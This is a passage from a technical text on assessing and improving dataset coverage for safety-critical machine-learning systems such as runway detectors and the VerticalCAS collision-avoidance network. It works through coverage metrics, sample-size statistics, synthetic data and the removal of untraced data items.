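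It is unclear how well this carries over to neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with testing deep learning systems, calls the importance of small combinations an assumption of its method, and predicting a model's behaviour under larger ones an open challenge. It may carry over poorly because difficulties in an image can add up, whereas two conditions in a program often cause a failure by triggering the same faulty branch. Distance makes the runway smaller, dusk makes it darker, and water can hide the markings. A detector might cope with any two of these but fail on all three, the cell that the pairwise count missed in the invented example.

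Pairwise coverage is more persuasive as a minimum for a test set than as evidence that a training set is adequate. One test can expose a fault, but a network rarely learns a condition from one image. Gladisch and colleagues note that each variation may require many images, especially for training.

EASA's guidance leaves unclear whether developers should measure coverage by pairs of conditions or by full combinations. EASA asks for all pairs when developers evaluate the model, but asks that the test set cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness". A developer could use pairs for both and argue that pairs are the necessary level, or could report full combinations for the dataset. It is safer to publish both figures, list any larger combinations that experts consider dangerous, and give the number of items in each.

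Newer work sometimes blends the criteria into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), which assesses sets of simulated driving tests, uses a weighted mixture:

Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

Cov_d is the share of values covered for category *d*, w_d is that category's weight, and Cov_pair is coverage of selected pairs. The number α sets the balance between single values and pairs. If α is 0.5 and every valid pair counts, the invented runway dataset scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 95% = 97.5%. This score is convenient for ranking test sets, but it's a poor way to report on an ODD because it doesn't show which combination is missing. *WM-Cov* also includes the kind of failure as a category, which applies to simulated runs but not to training images.

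### Comparing one dataset with another

Two sets can have the same coverage and still cover different conditions. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* includes a second measure for this, the share of combinations in set B that set A lacks:

SDCC^t(B, A) = |B^t \ A^t| / |B^t|

The name is short for set difference combinatorial coverage. A value of 0 means A contains every combination found in B, and 1 means it contains none of them.

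The smaller runway detector example has two distances and two kinds of light, which give four combinations. In the split that put all 100 images of distant runways at dusk into the test set, the test set has all four combinations and the training set has three. SDCC from test to training is 1/4, because one of the four tested combinations is absent from training. In the opposite direction it is 0/3, because every combination in the training set also appears in the test set. If the 100 images were in the training set instead, the two values would swap, so a developer should calculate both.

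*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes using the same comparison after deployment, between the combinations in the training data and those that occur in operation. Comparing the two sets in either direction doesn't reveal a combination missing from both, so this measure can't replace counting how many of the required cells the data cover.

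### Subspaces, clusters and small domains

Other researchers have tried to keep the task manageable without relying on pairs. EASA and Collins Aerospace collaborated on ForMuLA, a project on mathematical methods for assuring machine learning. The project's 2023 report, presented in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, uses a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the developer checks completeness by dividing the ODD into subspaces and confirming that each has enough examples, which resembles a count of cells.

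ForMuLA demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result visually from a plot. It did not settle how finely to divide the ODD. It also relied partly on Latin hypercube sampling, which splits each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are samples and uses each interval once. Sixty samples over three parameters would cover every interval of every parameter but only 60 of the 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 cells. For networks with a few numerical inputs, a developer can cover the combinations much more densely. Cofer's presentation lists dense coverage of the ODD as feasible for some low-complexity systems.

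Weissensteiner and colleagues (2023) group similar scenarios by clustering, so that automated vehicles can be tested on fewer of them. Their method starts from k-means, which assigns each scenario to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Stefani and colleagues object that the method does not account for interactions between parameters. Clusters also form where scenarios are common, so a rare combination such as far, dusk and wet could disappear into a larger group. Clustering is a reasonable way to choose among many similar tests, but it does not list the empty cells.

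Geometric measures have a similar weakness. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Hirschle and colleagues (2024) on drawing a sphere around each sample and adding up the volumes. The resulting coverage figure depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100% when spheres overlap.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) divide the ODD into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. Their example is an automated shunting locomotive in a simulated rail yard in Munich. They restrict it to one route, in sunshine between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and split the route into four sections where the track layout changes. They place a cube on or beside the track instead of listing every possible obstacle, such as people and animals. The cube's edge length ranges from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 metres in half-metre steps. Eight arrangements with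 seven sizes each make 56 test runs.

The cubes make the list of obstacles finite, and Schäfer and Cichon suggest that this could avoid having to prove that a list of real objects is complete. In published results for two of the sections, with the cube on the locomotive's own track, the system stopped correctly for cubes of 0.5 to 1.5 metres but failed with every cube of 2 metres or more. A list of small objects would have missed this failure. The software that groups laser measurements into objects did not recognise the largest cubes.

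But the argument depends on how the system detects obstacles. This one uses laser measurements to check whether anything is on the track, without identifying it, so a cube is a fair substitute for a wagon or a rock. A camera network trained on pictures of people may respond quite differently to a person and a cube. Dividing the domain lets the developer complete and approve one part before starting on the next, but it doesn't reduce the total number of cells. Splitting the runway detector's 15 cells by distance, for example, gives three small domains of five cells each. Schäfer and Cichon have tested only one small part of the locomotive's possible work, and have not yet tested rain, night or coupling to wagons.

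### Counting the states of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues count full combinations, but first remove those they consider unnecessary. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Use these dependencies to exclude combinations that are impossible or uncritical.
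4. Divide each parameter into ranges, with finer ranges where safety depends more on the exact value.
5. Count the cells that contain data and list the empty ones.

Some dependencies are exact because they follow from physics, while others are statistical and an engineer has to estimate them from data. Stefani and colleagues would require the certification authority's agreement before excluding a combination only because it is improbable. Their procedure does not yet handle categories that have no natural order.

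They applied it to VerticalCAS (called VCAS earlier), a neural-network system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. It has only five inputs, so they skipped the grouping step. The closest approach is the moment when the two aircraft are nearest each other.

| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins after fixing two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
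| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Stefani and colleagues removed 99.7% of the states by fixing two inputs. They ignored the previous advice because it keeps the system from changing its advice too often and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios.

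The next reduction uses an altitude bound. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach. If the other aircraft flies level, the gap can close no faster than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can therefore shrink by at most 53.3τ feet, so the largest gap from which a collision is still possible is:

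h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the bound is 100 + 533 = 633 feet, and the researchers exclude any state with a larger gap. The bound reaches the edge of the ODD when 100 + 53.3τ = 1,500, which gives τ = 1,400 / 53.3, or about 26 seconds. When more time than that remains, they keep the whole altitude range.

They also exclude states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when their own aircraft is below the other and descending. Together, the two rules reduce the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. Based on the bin counts, the altitude bound removes about 39,000 combinations and the rule on diverging aircraft removes about 76,000.

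| | Before the two rules | After the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Coverage fell although the data stayed the same, because the rules removed 60% of all combinations but 69% of those with data (4,454 combinations). The procedure still saves work, since the developer now has 74,415 empty combinations to fill instead of 185,545. A script lists the empty combinations, and the developer can turn each into a new scenario, run it and count again.

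The data are records of simulated encounters that the researchers ran for earlier studies, not the networks' training set. The 2.62% is therefore the share of combinations that the system has flown through in simulation, and the figure for the training data might be completely different. The number of rows is also a poor guide to coverage, because the file's 1.97 million rows fill only 6,455 combinations. Successive rows come from the same flight paths, so many probably fall into the same few cells.

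The choice of criterion also makes a large difference in practice, because data can seem to cover each of three parameters well while missing almost all of their combinations. *Coverage-Driven Verification*, by Stefani and colleagues, examines VCAS simulation data from the same line of earlier experiments one parameter at a time. The data fill 64% of the ranges for the aircraft's own vertical rate, 90% for relative altitude and 100% for time to the closest approach. The two papers use somewhat different limits for altitude and time, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the different limits are unlikely to explain the gap between 64% and 2.62%.

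### Whether the exclusions leave out dangerous states

Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. For the altitude bound, this argument is sound as long as the other aircraft flies level. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap can close twice as fast. The bound at ten seconds before the closest approach then rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. The whole altitude range matters at about 13 seconds or more before that point, instead of 26 or more. Stefani and colleagues give this correction themselves. Until a developer applies it and restores the other aircraft's vertical rate as a parameter, even 100% coverage would apply only to encounters with level traffic.

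Ignoring the previous advice is harder to justify, because the network receives it as an input and it is meant to influence the next advice. A combination of altitude, vertical rate and time could then count as covered after a test with only one of the nine kinds of previous advice, even though the system might respond differently to the other eight.

The rule on diverging aircraft is the weakest of the exclusions, and it removes the most combinations after the two inputs have been fixed. It assumes that aircraft moving apart will continue to do so, but pilots can reverse a climb or descent. For example, the rule excludes the case where an aircraft is 200 feet below level traffic and descending at 200 feet per minute, with 30 seconds to the closest approach. If the aircraft keeps descending at that rate, it will pass 300 feet below. But if it starts to climb at 500 feet per minute after five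 seconds, it will sink to about 217 feet below and then regain about 208 feet, ignoring the time needed to change direction. The two aircraft will then nearly collide, with less than 10 feet between their altitudes.

The two rules also rest on conflicting assumptions. The altitude bound is based on the fastest possible closure, whatever the aircraft is doing now, while the rule on diverging aircraft is based on the current direction continuing. A developer who applied the bound's reasoning consistently would keep most diverging states, except those with too little time left to reverse. Keeping all diverging states within the altitude bound would double the number of combinations to cover, to 152,832.

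These states matter particularly for a system that gives advice, because bad advice could cause the reversal. If a network wrongly tells a descending pilot to climb towards traffic above, it creates danger in a situation that the rule classes as harmless. It would be better to test less critical combinations more sparsely than to exclude them, for instance by using wider ranges for the vertical rate, and the procedure of Stefani and colleagues already allows this. They present the VerticalCAS study as a proof of concept, and a real project could make this change without altering the rest of the method.

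Excluding a combination also affects backward tracing, because any data in that combination then count as untraced. In the simulations, the aircraft that received the advice began to climb or descend about 30 seconds before the closest approach, while the other flew level. Many of the records in the 4,454 excluded combinations therefore probably show the advised aircraft moving away from the other after a successful manoeuvre. If a developer applied the same rule to training data, similar examples would be untraced and could be removed, although the network may need them to learn when not to change a safe course.

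## Deciding how much data each condition needs and filling the gaps

A single image is enough to make a cell count as covered, so developers also need to set a minimum number of items for each cell. They can calculate this minimum for test data but have to find it by experiment for training data.

### How many test images a condition needs

Let p be the share of all possible images in a cell on which the detector fails. If the developer tests n independent images from that cell, the detector passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. When every image passes, the developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that remains is the solution of:

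(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if the detector passes 300 independent images without a failure, its failure rate in that cell is probably below 3/300, or 1%. If it fails on one image, the developer needs about 474 images in total to support the same claim, and if it fails on two, about 630.

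Stricter targets quickly become impractical. Durand and colleagues allow their runway detector to fail in one approach out of 10,000. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so they estimate it with a simulator instead.

The 95% confidence also applies to only one cell at a time. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in all 15 required cells of the larger invented runway detector. The detector has a 5% chance of processing 300 images from any one cell without a failure, so the chance that it does this in at least one cell is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. To be 95% confident about all 15 cells together, the developer needs about 570 images in each.

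### Near-duplicate images

The rule of three assumes independent images, but consecutive frames from one landing show almost the same scene. The test set of Durand and colleagues has 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If a detector passed them all and the images were independent, its failure rate would probably be below 0.09%. Counting each flight as a single item raises that limit to 28%, and the right limit is somewhere between the two.

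Survey statisticians use a correction for this. If n images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the images are worth roughly:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Take a cell with 300 images, 30 from each of ten landings, and a detector that passes them all:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
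| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation nearly quadruples the limit. Developers should therefore set a minimum number of landings and airports as well as images. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study at Airbus, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had real images from 27 airports but used only 1,000 images for training because those of the same airport looked so alike.

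### Why training data have no such rule

Unlike test images, training images change the detector. How many a condition needs depends on how difficult the condition is, which network the developer uses and what else is in the training set. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) added real images of one kind of weather at a time to clear-weather training data. Adding snow or rain images improved results in fog more than adding fog images did, so the number of fog images would have been a poor guide to performance in fog.

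Variety within a condition matters too. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added artificial fog to 270,000 street images. Detectors trained on 75% of the images, with mixed fog densities, did about as well as detectors trained on all of them with a single density.

Developers can use a learning curve instead of a fixed rule to decide how much data each condition needs. They train the network several times with increasing amounts of data from one cell, keep the rest of the training set the same, and measure failures on a fixed test set for that cell. Suppose the detector fails on 16% of test images when trained on 100 images from the cell, 12% with 200 and 9% with 400. Each doubling removes a quarter of the failures. If this trend continued, the developers would need about 2,100 images to reach 4.5% and about 80,000 to reach 1%. At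 that point, a better camera or a narrower ODD may be cheaper than more data.

Such forecasts are uncertain because real curves are rarely this smooth. *RailSyn* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained nine detectors to find foreign objects on railway tracks, adding between 100 and 500 generated images to 398 real ones. It measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and locating them accurately without false detections. YOLO12's AP rose from 37.6 to 42.5 with 100 extra images, but fell to 36.0 with 400. Another detector, DEIM, scored highest with 500. Developers should repeat each training run with different random seeds, and redraw the curve if they change the network.

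### Ranking the gaps

Suppose that the developer of the larger runway detector sets a minimum of 300 images per cell. The 10,800 images that link to required cells are distributed as follows:

| Distance and light | Dry | Wet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, day | 2,400 | 1,100 | 240 |
| Near, dusk | 900 | 420 | Excluded |
| Mid, day | 2,000 | 800 | 60 |
| Mid, dusk | 600 | 150 | Excluded |
| Far, day | 1,200 | 500 | 0 |
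| Far, dusk | 430 | 0 | Excluded |

Ten of the 15 cells reach the minimum, three have some data but not enough, and two are empty. Completeness is therefore 87%, but only 67% of the cells have sufficient data. Even the 67% is too high, because the table combines the training, validation and test sets. If the developer wants 300 test images and another 300 training images in each cell, only seven cells have enough.

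Filling the smallest cells first is not always best. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, rank gaps by risk. Their concept, developed at Bosch and the University of Kassel, compares how often each combination of conditions occurs in the training data and in the target ODD. The total risk is:

R = Σ p(o) · R(o)

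Here p(o) is the probability of the combination o, and R(o) is the model's expected loss under it. A developer can turn this into a ranking by multiplying the share of approaches that meet the condition, the highest failure rate not yet ruled out, and a weight for how serious a failure would be. The failure rates below assume, optimistically, that all the images in a cell are independent test images and the detector passes every one. Each score is this product times 10,000.

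| Cell | Images | Share of approaches | Highest failure rate | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, dusk, wet | 0 | 3% | 100% | 1 | 300 |
| Far, day, snow | 0 | 1% | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Mid, dusk, wet | 150 | 3% | 2% | 2 | 12 |
| Mid, day, snow | 60 | 1% | 5% | 2 | 10 |
| Near, day, snow | 240 | 1% | 1.25% | 3 | 4 |

The empty cells rank first, even though a failure far from the runway leaves the pilot more time to react. Wet runways at dusk and middle distance rank above snowy ones by day, despite having more than twice as many images, because pilots encounter them three times as often. This order depends on the invented shares and weights, so the developer should record where such numbers come from.

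### Real-world proportions or enough rare conditions

Multiplying by frequency moves rare conditions down the list, and engineers disagree about whether a dataset should also contain fewer examples of them. Durand and colleagues want the training, validation and test sets to follow the same distribution as the ODD. The failure rate on such a test set directly estimates the rate in service. Training in realistic proportions also makes the network perform best in the most common conditions and avoids over-representing rare objects, which could cause false alarms.

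The argument against realistic proportions is that an average can hide a dangerous weakness. If a detector fails on 50% of images in a condition that makes up 1% of operation, and on 0.5% elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.995%. It meets a 1% target while missing half the runways in the rare condition. Realistic proportions also require more images. The developer would have to collect about 30,000 to get 300 of that condition, whereas 15 cells with 300 images each need only 4,500.

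Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, choose test data for their ability to expose faults. They look for missing combinations of conditions, add test items, and check whether the measured performance falls, as it did in both of their case studies, on recognising stop signs and finding railway tracks. They filter the suggested combinations by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain, because a program can generate unlikely ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

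Both demands appear in the *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021). Each operating situation must be sufficiently represented, but a dataset for evaluating operational performance must follow the proportions expected in operation. These are compatible for test data if the developer weights the results. With w_c as the expected share of cell c in operation, n_c as its number of test images and k_c as the number of failures, the estimated failure rate is:

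p = Σ w_c · k_c / n_c

Suppose a detector fails on 2 of 300 images in ordinary conditions and 30 of 300 in a rare one. The raw failure rate is 32/600, or 5.3%. If the rare condition makes up 3% of operation, the weighted rate is 0.97 × 0.67% + 0.03 × 10% = 0.9%. If the true share is 6%, the weighted rate is 1.2%, so the developer needs good evidence for the weights.

Weighting corrects the proportions between cells but not the selection within them. If the developer picked the 30 failures because they were difficult, no weight can turn them into an estimate for ordinary operation. It is therefore better to keep separate test sets for separate claims:

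| Claim | Test data |
|---|---|
| The average failure rate in service is acceptable | A random sample in operational proportions, or weighted cells |
| The detector works in every required condition | A minimum number of independent items per cell |
| Engineers have looked hard for faults | Difficult items, with no failure rate calculated from them |

Training data have no equivalent solution. A developer can give rare items more weight in the loss or show them to the network more often, but neither method adds new examples. The practical choice is to train with several data mixtures and compare the weighted average and the results in each cell.

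### Checking distributions and density

Once an ODD specifies proportions, a developer can test whether the data follow them. For categories, the chi-square test compares the observed number O in each category with the expected number E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The invented dataset has 8,300 images by day and 2,500 at dusk. If the ODD specifies 75% day and 25% dusk, the expected numbers are 8,100 and 2,700, so χ² = 200²/8,100 + 200²/2,700 = 19.8. This is far above 3.84, the 5% threshold for two categories, so the test rejects the match even though the shares are off by less than two percentage points. With 83 images by day and 25 at dusk, the same proportions, χ² is only 0.2 and the test does not reject the match. Large datasets nearly always fail and small ones nearly always pass, so developers should also state how large a difference they will tolerate. Near-duplicates make the test even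 more likely to reject.

For measured quantities such as distance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. Like the chi-square test on light, it checks only one parameter at a time.

Kernel density estimation can find holes inside a cell. It places a small bump K on each data point and adds the bumps together. In one dimension, with n points x_i and bump width h, the density is:

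f(x) = 1/(n · h) · Σ K((x − x_i)/h)

If all 430 images of distant dry runways at dusk were taken between 2 and 2.3 nautical miles away, the cell would pass its minimum, but the estimated density near 2.8 nautical miles would be close to zero. The estimate depends on the kernel width h, since a large h can smooth over real gaps and a small h can show gaps between images that are close enough together. With many parameters, the images are spread so thinly that the estimated density is close to zero almost everywhere.

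Hao and colleagues apply a related idea to image features. They draw a ball around each real image, as Hirschle and colleagues do with samples, but make it small where images are dense and large where they are sparse. They then examined images from an existing synthetic dataset near the poorly covered regions, and found unrealistic railway backgrounds, implausibly placed objects and unnaturally sharp edges. But the features are 4,096 numbers calculated by an AI model, so a poorly covered region doesn't correspond to a named condition such as dusk, and somebody has to look at the images to interpret it.

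A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell which of two datasets an item came from. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between them. Durand and colleagues propose using a discriminator to check a test set, along with S², an FAA indicator of training coverage that so far applies only to a single artificial neuron. A discriminator can easily miss a rare condition that one dataset lacks. Suppose 1% of the images in one dataset show night, and the other dataset has no night images but otherwise matches. Even the best possible discriminator would be right only 50.5% of the time. A discriminator may also succeed because of a trivial difference, such as a watermark.

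### What MLEAP found

Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out MLEAP, a two-year project that EASA commissioned partly to find out how well such methods assess completeness and representativeness. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), identifies more than 15 factors that influence these two properties, in three groups: technical requirements that shape the ODD, the development process, and other data quality requirements. The project team reviewed more than 80 references and selected the methods they considered applicable.

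The experiments started with small practice datasets, then used larger familiar ones, and finally covered three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The data included tables, images and numerical representations of speech, but the speech experiments gave no helpful results.

No tested method isolated even a subset of the influence factors, largely because most were designed for other purposes. All the methods gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret, and none was sufficient on its own. The consortium still called the results encouraging and dismissed few methods. It recommends using the ODD to specify the data first, then adjusting the dataset based on the trained model's behaviour. This supports counting items per cell as a starting point, then using statistical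 checks to find what the cells leave out.

### Finding or making the missing data

The easiest way to fill a gap is to search existing recordings. Some of the 1,200 untraced images in the invented dataset may belong in cells with too few images and lack only a tag. If that fails, the developer can plan new recordings around the gaps. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described planning camera recordings this way, but another pointed out that some required items are very hard to collect. For example, engineers have to search long recordings for the few frames that show animals on the road. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) analyses what existing urban datasets lack before planning new drives. It also considers adding weather and map data from public services, but warns that these may be less accurate than the dataset's own records.

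When real data are too rare or dangerous to collect, developers can generate synthetic data, which EASA divides into three classes. Class 1 consists of basic transformations of real images, such as scaling or changing the brightness. Engineers usually call this augmentation. Class 2 combines parts of real images, for example by pasting a person onto another background. Class 3 is fully or mostly artificial, such as a scene from a flight simulator.

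Moustafa and colleagues propose a loop for using such data. The developer generates test scenes to find conditions where the model performs badly, generates training images for those conditions, then retrains and tests again. They distinguish gaps that more data could close from errors caused by noise or ambiguity in the images, which more data won't fix. They report no experiment. One risk is that the model may improve only on the generator's images if the same generator supplies both training and test scenes.

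### Whether synthetic images help in the missing condition

Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center ran the most direct experiment, in *Filling the Gaps*. They trained a network to detect people from a drone meant to fly at 4 to 103 metres, but gave it real images only from below 70 metres. Average precision (AP) was 56 on other images from below 70 metres and 27 on 588 real images from above. They then made three classes of synthetic images for the missing altitudes, 2,800 of each, and added different amounts to the 1,154 real training images. Class 1 images, made by shrinking and combining real ones, raised AP above 70 metres to 44. Class 2 and 3 images barely helped, and larger amounts had no effect or made the results worse.

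The simplest method probably performed best because all the real images came from the same grassy area. When Rüter and colleagues trained on synthetic images alone and tested on 60 images from another dataset, Class 1 scored only half as well as Class 2. Shrinking an image can simulate a higher altitude, but transformations of this kind can't produce images of an airport that nobody has photographed.

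Chigot and colleagues tested whether simulator images could make up for a lack of night images when training a runway detector. A detector trained on 1,000 real daytime images scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 on 200 real night images. After they added 10,000 simulator images, half of them at night, the day score rose to 66.8 and the night score to 43.4, a large gain but still far below the day score. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra airports rather than the night images, because the synthetic images came from 199 airports instead of 19. They published no night score for a detector trained with synthetic daytime images only, which would have helped separate the two effects.

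The railway study shows why this comparison matters. Hao and colleagues improved all nine detectors by 1.9 to 4.9 AP points, using the best amount of synthetic images for each. They chose that amount using the same 102 real images on which they measured the gain, which probably exaggerates it. As a control, they also added 500 ordinary photographs unrelated to railways. On a more lenient version of AP, these raised DEIM from 72.0 to 76.4, almost as much as the railway images did (77.1). The photographs lowered another detector, YOLO11, from 62.6 to 58.6, while the railway images raised it to 67.3. An improvement in one detector is therefore weak evidence that synthetic images filled a particular gap. A separate set of 200 bad-weather images raised DEIM by half a point, but the test used clean images, so it doesn't show whether detection improved in bad weather.

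Images that look realistic to people may not be useful for training. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's artificial fog to that of an established method in 93% of comparisons. But a detector trained on this fog and then fine-tuned on real fog in the standard way did worse than one trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, it did better, but by at most 1.2 points. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that synthetic images reduced the amount of real data needed to train a pallet detector but could not replace it.

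### When a synthetic image counts as coverage

In an afternoon, a developer could fill the cell for distant wet runways at dusk with 300 simulator images and raise coverage from 13 to 14 of the 15 cells. Before counting them, the developer should check that the finished images look like wet runways at dusk and that they show many different scenes.

When synthetic images are used for training, the developer must also show that they improve results on real images from the empty cell. The comparison should include a detector trained with the same number of synthetic images from other cells, and results in the remaining cells should not get worse. Synthetic data can reduce the need for real data from the empty cell, but the developer still needs some real test images from it to confirm the benefit.

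*Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset of traffic signs, points out that the requirements for test data are considerably higher than for training data. Results on synthetic test images have to predict results on real ones, whereas a training image only has to help the model learn. Developers can check whether the results match by using pairs of real and synthetic images. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), researchers generate a synthetic twin from the labels of each real image and compare the model's results on both. They then generate scenes that the real data lack, but only if the results transfer. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) also use one-to-one pairs to measure how changes to sensor images affect a model.

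The comparison has to cover failures as well as overall agreement. Suppose a detector fails on both images in 8 of 200 pairs, only on the real image in 10, and only on the synthetic one in 2. The results agree in 94% of pairs, but the synthetic images reproduce only 8 of the 18 real failures. Even a better match covers only conditions that have real twins, so the developer needs a separate argument for extending it to an empty cell. Durand and colleagues avoid the problem by using 5,000 synthetic images for training and none in the final test set, and they want flight tests to validate any simulator.

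Until such evidence exists, the developer should report real and synthetic coverage separately.

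## Finding and removing data that represent no required condition

Backward tracing produces a list of data items that link to no required cell. In the draft aviation standard, the purpose of backward tracing is to eliminate undesirable data, but the list is a poor guide to what to delete. Some items on it are good images with a missing tag, and some of the most harmful items in a dataset don't appear on it because they have valid links.

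### What makes an item undesirable

An item can be undesirable for at least seven reasons:

| Problem | Example for a runway detector | Whether backward tracing finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A night landing | Yes, if the tags are right |
| Physically impossible | A simulated view from inside a hill | Only if the tags show that it is impossible |
| Corrupted | A picture that is half grey after a transmission error | No |
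| Mislabelled | Runway corners ten pixels from their true position | No |
| Duplicated | Forty nearly identical frames from one landing | No, though a crowded cell is a hint |
| From an unsuitable source | A simulator whose runways look unlike real ones | No |
| Maliciously altered | A picture from which somebody has deleted the runway's label | No |

Tracing images to an ODD can miss many that should be removed. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the LARD dataset. They planned 30 images of each of about 980 runways from each of five image generators, or about 147,000 in total, but kept only about 110,000. The rejected images included views from inside hills or below ground, runways with missing markings, and runways whose surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. All the flight positions were within the ODD, so checking those positions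 against it would not have exposed these images.

Removing bad data can also create a gap in coverage. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because their satellite images were too poor. Aircraft still land at those 40 airports, so a developer whose ODD includes them is now missing data for them. Developers therefore have to do forward tracing after every deletion.

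Removing duplicates requires a similar compromise. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images of one runway may be so alike that the model overfits, memorising its examples instead of learning a general pattern. But with only a few dozen images per runway, the dataset may lack extreme values of some parameters.

### Telling errors from rare cases

A program that discards statistically unusual items will remove rare valid conditions along with the errors. Kaakai and colleagues avoid this by classifying data by where they fall relative to the ODD instead of by how rare they are. The examples below use their takeoff model, whose ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

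| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at valid extremes together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Extremes that can't occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
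| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a processing error | The same outlier after a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Edge cases and feasible corner cases stay in the dataset even if they are rare, because the model has to work at the limits of its ODD. Kaakai and colleagues require infeasible corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties to be kept out of the training data because they fall outside the intended function, but report no experiment on the effect of doing so.

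Inliers and novelties are hard to find because their recorded values look normal, so backward tracing links them to valid cells. In the novelty example, the ODD omits air temperature, and the model responds to an aircraft at Mach 0.3 as if it were flying at Mach 0.225. Adding temperature to the ODD lets the developer recognise such items as outliers.

An item's category also depends on which ODD the developer traces it to. For example, a takeoff at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model because the model handles no altitudes below zero. The same takeoff is a feasible corner case for the ML constituent that contains the model. The developer would leave it out of the model's training set but use it to test whether the constituent passes such inputs to another function.

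Some outliers reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to include them, a cargo takeoff at Mach 0.45 is valid data and the ODD's upper limit is too low. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers before finalizing the ODD, and again when data arrive from service.

### Deciding what to do with each untraced item

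The order of the checks matters because a developer can't tell whether an item belongs in the ODD until its tags are correct. The developer works down the following table and stops at the first row that fits.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A tag is missing, or conflicts with the picture or the sensor log | Repair the metadata and trace the item again |
| The file is damaged, or shows a scene that couldn't exist | Delete it and look for the fault that produced it |
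| The system is supposed to handle this condition | Ask the people responsible for the system to extend the ODD, and hold the item back until they decide |
| The condition is just outside a limit | Keep the item for robustness tests, and use it in training only if an experiment shows a benefit |
| The system might meet the condition by mistake | Keep the item for tests outside the ODD |
| None of these applies | Delete it from the working dataset |

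If an item worth keeping has a wrong label, the developer also relabels it before using it in training or tests.

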